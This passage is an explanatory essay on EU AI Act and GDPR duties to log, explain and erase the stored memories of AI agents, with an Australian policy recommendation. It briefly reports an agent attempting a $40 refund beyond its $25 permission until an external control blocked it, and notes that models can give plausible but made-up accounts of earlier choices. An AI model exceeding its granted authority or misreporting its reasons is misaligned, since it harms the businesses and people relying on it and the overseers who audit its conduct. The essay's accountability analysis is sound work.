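The explanation must "enable the data subject to understand and challenge the automated decision", according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The company must describe the procedure and principles it applied so that people can understand which of their data it used, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). If the company considers some of this information a trade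 secret, it must turn to an authority or court, which balances the competing interests.

The Court did not think a complex formula would be a good enough explanation. It suggested that a company might instead tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. An engineer can run this form of the counterfactual test on a conventional credit model by changing one number and recalculating the score.

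The employer would have to find out whether the rejected applicant would have made the shortlist if the note had said "available now". It would need to restore the agent's memory as it stood in December, change the note and run the same model again, probably several times. She might make the shortlist in seven runs out of ten with the changed note, compared with two out of ten with the original. It is unclear whether a court would accept an explanation in that form, but a single yes or no would hide the variation. Asking the model why it rejected her would be easier, but a model's explanation of an earlier choice can be plausible and made up, as the hangman experiments showed.

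A decision can fall under these rules even if a person signs it. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a score can itself be an automated decision if a third party draws strongly on it. Article 86 of the AI Act separately gives people a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in certain decisions that a deployer bases on its output. This right can help someone whose case a person reviewed, but, like the logging duties, it applies only to systems classified as high-risk.

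### A decision based on an old note

A six-month minimum retention period suits a system that uses information soon after receiving it. If the employer and the provider kept every log for exactly six months, they would delete the record of the applicant's March message on 10 September, three months before the agent used the note. The December log would show that the agent retrieved "limited availability", but nobody could check what the applicant had written or see that the limit had ended in September.

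The retention period must also suit the system's purpose, so an authority could reasonably argue that records of a note should be kept for at least as long as the note can affect decisions, although the Act doesn't state that rule.

Reconstructing the store also takes more than a record of individual decisions. An engineer needs either a copy from the time of the decision, or an earlier copy and a log of every later addition, edit and deletion, which the engineer can replay up to that time. If the log lacked one edit, the reconstructed store would differ from the one the agent had.

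The duty to log substantial modifications may not help. For systems that continue to learn after release, the Act does not count changes as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the initial assessment. A provider might describe ordinary note-taking as such a change. Lawyers could also dispute whether adding a note to a file is learning, since the weights stay the same.

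The table lists the records an investigator would need and whether the AI Act clearly requires them for a high-risk system.

| Record | Question it answers | Clearly required? |
|---|---|---|
| Model and system version | Which weights and settings produced the action? | In part: the technical documentation must describe versions, but no rule expressly requires the version in each log entry |
| Full context of each call | What could the model read when it acted? | No |
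| State of the memory store | What did the system have stored, including entries it failed to retrieve? | No |
| Retrieval results | Which entries reached the model? | No, except that biometric logs must identify the database searched |
| Summaries and other derived memories, with their sources | Did information change or disappear before the decision? | No |
| Tool permissions and approvals | What could the agent do, and who had allowed it? | In part: the provider must document oversight measures, but no rule expressly requires the permissions in force at each action |

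"No" in the table means the Act does not name the record. An authority could still argue that Article 12's general wording covers it, since the risks of an agent with a memory are hard to identify without knowing what the agent retrieved. Technical standards may settle some of these questions. The Commission must also issue guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, and the July amendments extended the guidelines to the deployer's duties in Article 26.

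The first row has a further gap, because documentation can describe a model version without preserving a working copy. If the supplier has withdrawn that version by the time the applicant complains, the employer may know which version it used to reject her but be unable to run it.

The EU's AI Office can demand more than the standard logs for most systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. It can order companies to explain these systems and to retain the data it needs to assess compliance with the AI Act. A retention order can preserve stored data only from the day it is issued, so it can't recover a profile that a background process rewrote the week before.

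Good records may still leave the cause unknown. Even a complete retrieval log may not be enough to determine the value of any memory in it. In October 2026, according to ABC News, OpenAI had no satisfying explanation for two incidents involving its own agents, which suggests that even a developer with ample records may be unable to explain what happened.

### How much research covers stored state

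Providers who want to go beyond the legal minimum will find less research than they might expect. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents whose behaviour depends on information from earlier interactions, and proposed a standard called *temporal accountability*. A system that meets this standard can record what information it had, when it had it and why it acted, and can help people find and repair stored information that later proves contaminated. The standard applies to permissions, login credentials and unfinished commitments as well as notes.

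They coded each work by the operations it covered, often more than one. Of the 435 works, 269 (62%) covered retrieving stored information and 200 (46%) covered writing it. Only 88 (20%) covered auditing how a system had used its information, 66 (15%) forgetting, and 27 (6%) rollback, which means undoing the effects of bad information. None reported how often recovery from corrupted stored information succeeded or how much it cost.

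Ding and colleagues call these figures scoping estimates, not a census. The figures probably overstate how often the neglected topics are covered, because most of the searches targeted subjects such as deletion, permissions and rollback. Still, the share of works that covered forgetting, auditing or rollback rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026.

### Keeping evidence and erasing personal data

The applicant might ask the employer to delete her March message and everything based on it. Article 17 of the GDPR gives her a right to erasure in several situations, such as when the employer no longer needs the data for its original purpose. The employer can refuse if another law requires it to keep the data, or if it needs the data for a legal claim.

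The AI Act's retention rule looks like such a legal obligation, but the two laws refer to each other. The GDPR makes an exception for data that another law requires the employer to keep. The AI Act requires the employer to keep logs for six months unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Its Article 2 also states that the Act "shall not affect" the GDPR. The most workable reading is probably that the employer may keep the logs for the required period but needs a separate justification for anything more.

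On that reading, the records most useful to an investigator are also the hardest to defend against an erasure request, because the employer can't easily claim a legal obligation to keep the full context of every call when the Act does not clearly require it. Keeping full contexts also raises a privacy concern, since they can contain whole conversations and information about other people. A company that saves every context for accountability creates a second copy of its users' private information, which someone could steal or use for another purpose.

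In 2021 CNIL, the French data protection authority, recommended keeping logs of who accessed or changed personal data for six months to a year in most cases, and longer where an organisation can justify it. This fits the AI Act's minimum, but such logs usually contain far less than an agent's context, so keeping full transcripts for the same period may be harder to justify.

Erasure can also hurt the person who asks for it. If the applicant has the message and the note deleted before she asks why the agent rejected her, the employer may truthfully say it can no longer find out. She would do better to request an explanation and a copy of her data first. If she needs the data for a legal claim, Article 18 lets her ask the employer to keep it but restrict its use, even if the employer no longer needs it.

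An employer could apply such a restriction by moving the evidence to an archive that the agent can't search. The note would stop affecting decisions about her, but an investigator could still read it. The archive would need its own legal justification, strict limits on access and a deletion date. That date could fall after the time limit for challenging the decision, so that the evidence lasts as long as she might need it.

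After that, the employer could delete the text and keep only the provenance graph, as LinEra does. But even the graph might count as personal data as long as someone could link it to the applicant.

### Australia's recommendation on agents

Australia's parliamentary Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence has recommended rules on who should answer for an AI agent's actions. Both houses of parliament set up the committee on 20 August 2026, according to *From patchwork to playbook* by the lawyers Webb, Newcomb and colleagues (2026). The committee's final report, from 24 November, contains more than 40 recommendations, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.

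Recommendation 22 concerns agents that carry out tasks for which a person or company would otherwise be responsible. According to a summary by the business adviser Neely (2026) in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, the law must be able to hold that person or company accountable. The recommendation is advice to the government and is not yet law.

If a rule like this makes the employer responsible for whatever its agent does, a rejected applicant who claims compensation may not need to prove whether a note, a summary or the weights caused the rejection. The employer would still need to know the cause to correct the agent, and might want evidence to recover its losses from the software's provider.

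Neely argues that a company responsible for its agents is also responsible for the quality of its records, because an agent's account of its actions is worth little in a dispute. In a demonstration by ServiceNow, a business software company, an agent had permission to process refunds under $25. An $18 refund went through, and a control outside the model stopped one for $40. The record of that control is good evidence of what the agent was allowed to do and what it tried to do. It would not explain why the agent tried to refund $40, which might depend on a note about an earlier customer.

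Neely would require such records once an agent spends money, makes a commitment for a business or advises a customer, but considers a chat log enough for an agent that books a meeting. This keeps the cost of record-keeping down, but the type of action doesn't always show how much harm is possible. Losing a note about a severe nut allergy from a free restaurant reservation could do far more damage than a mistaken $40 refund.
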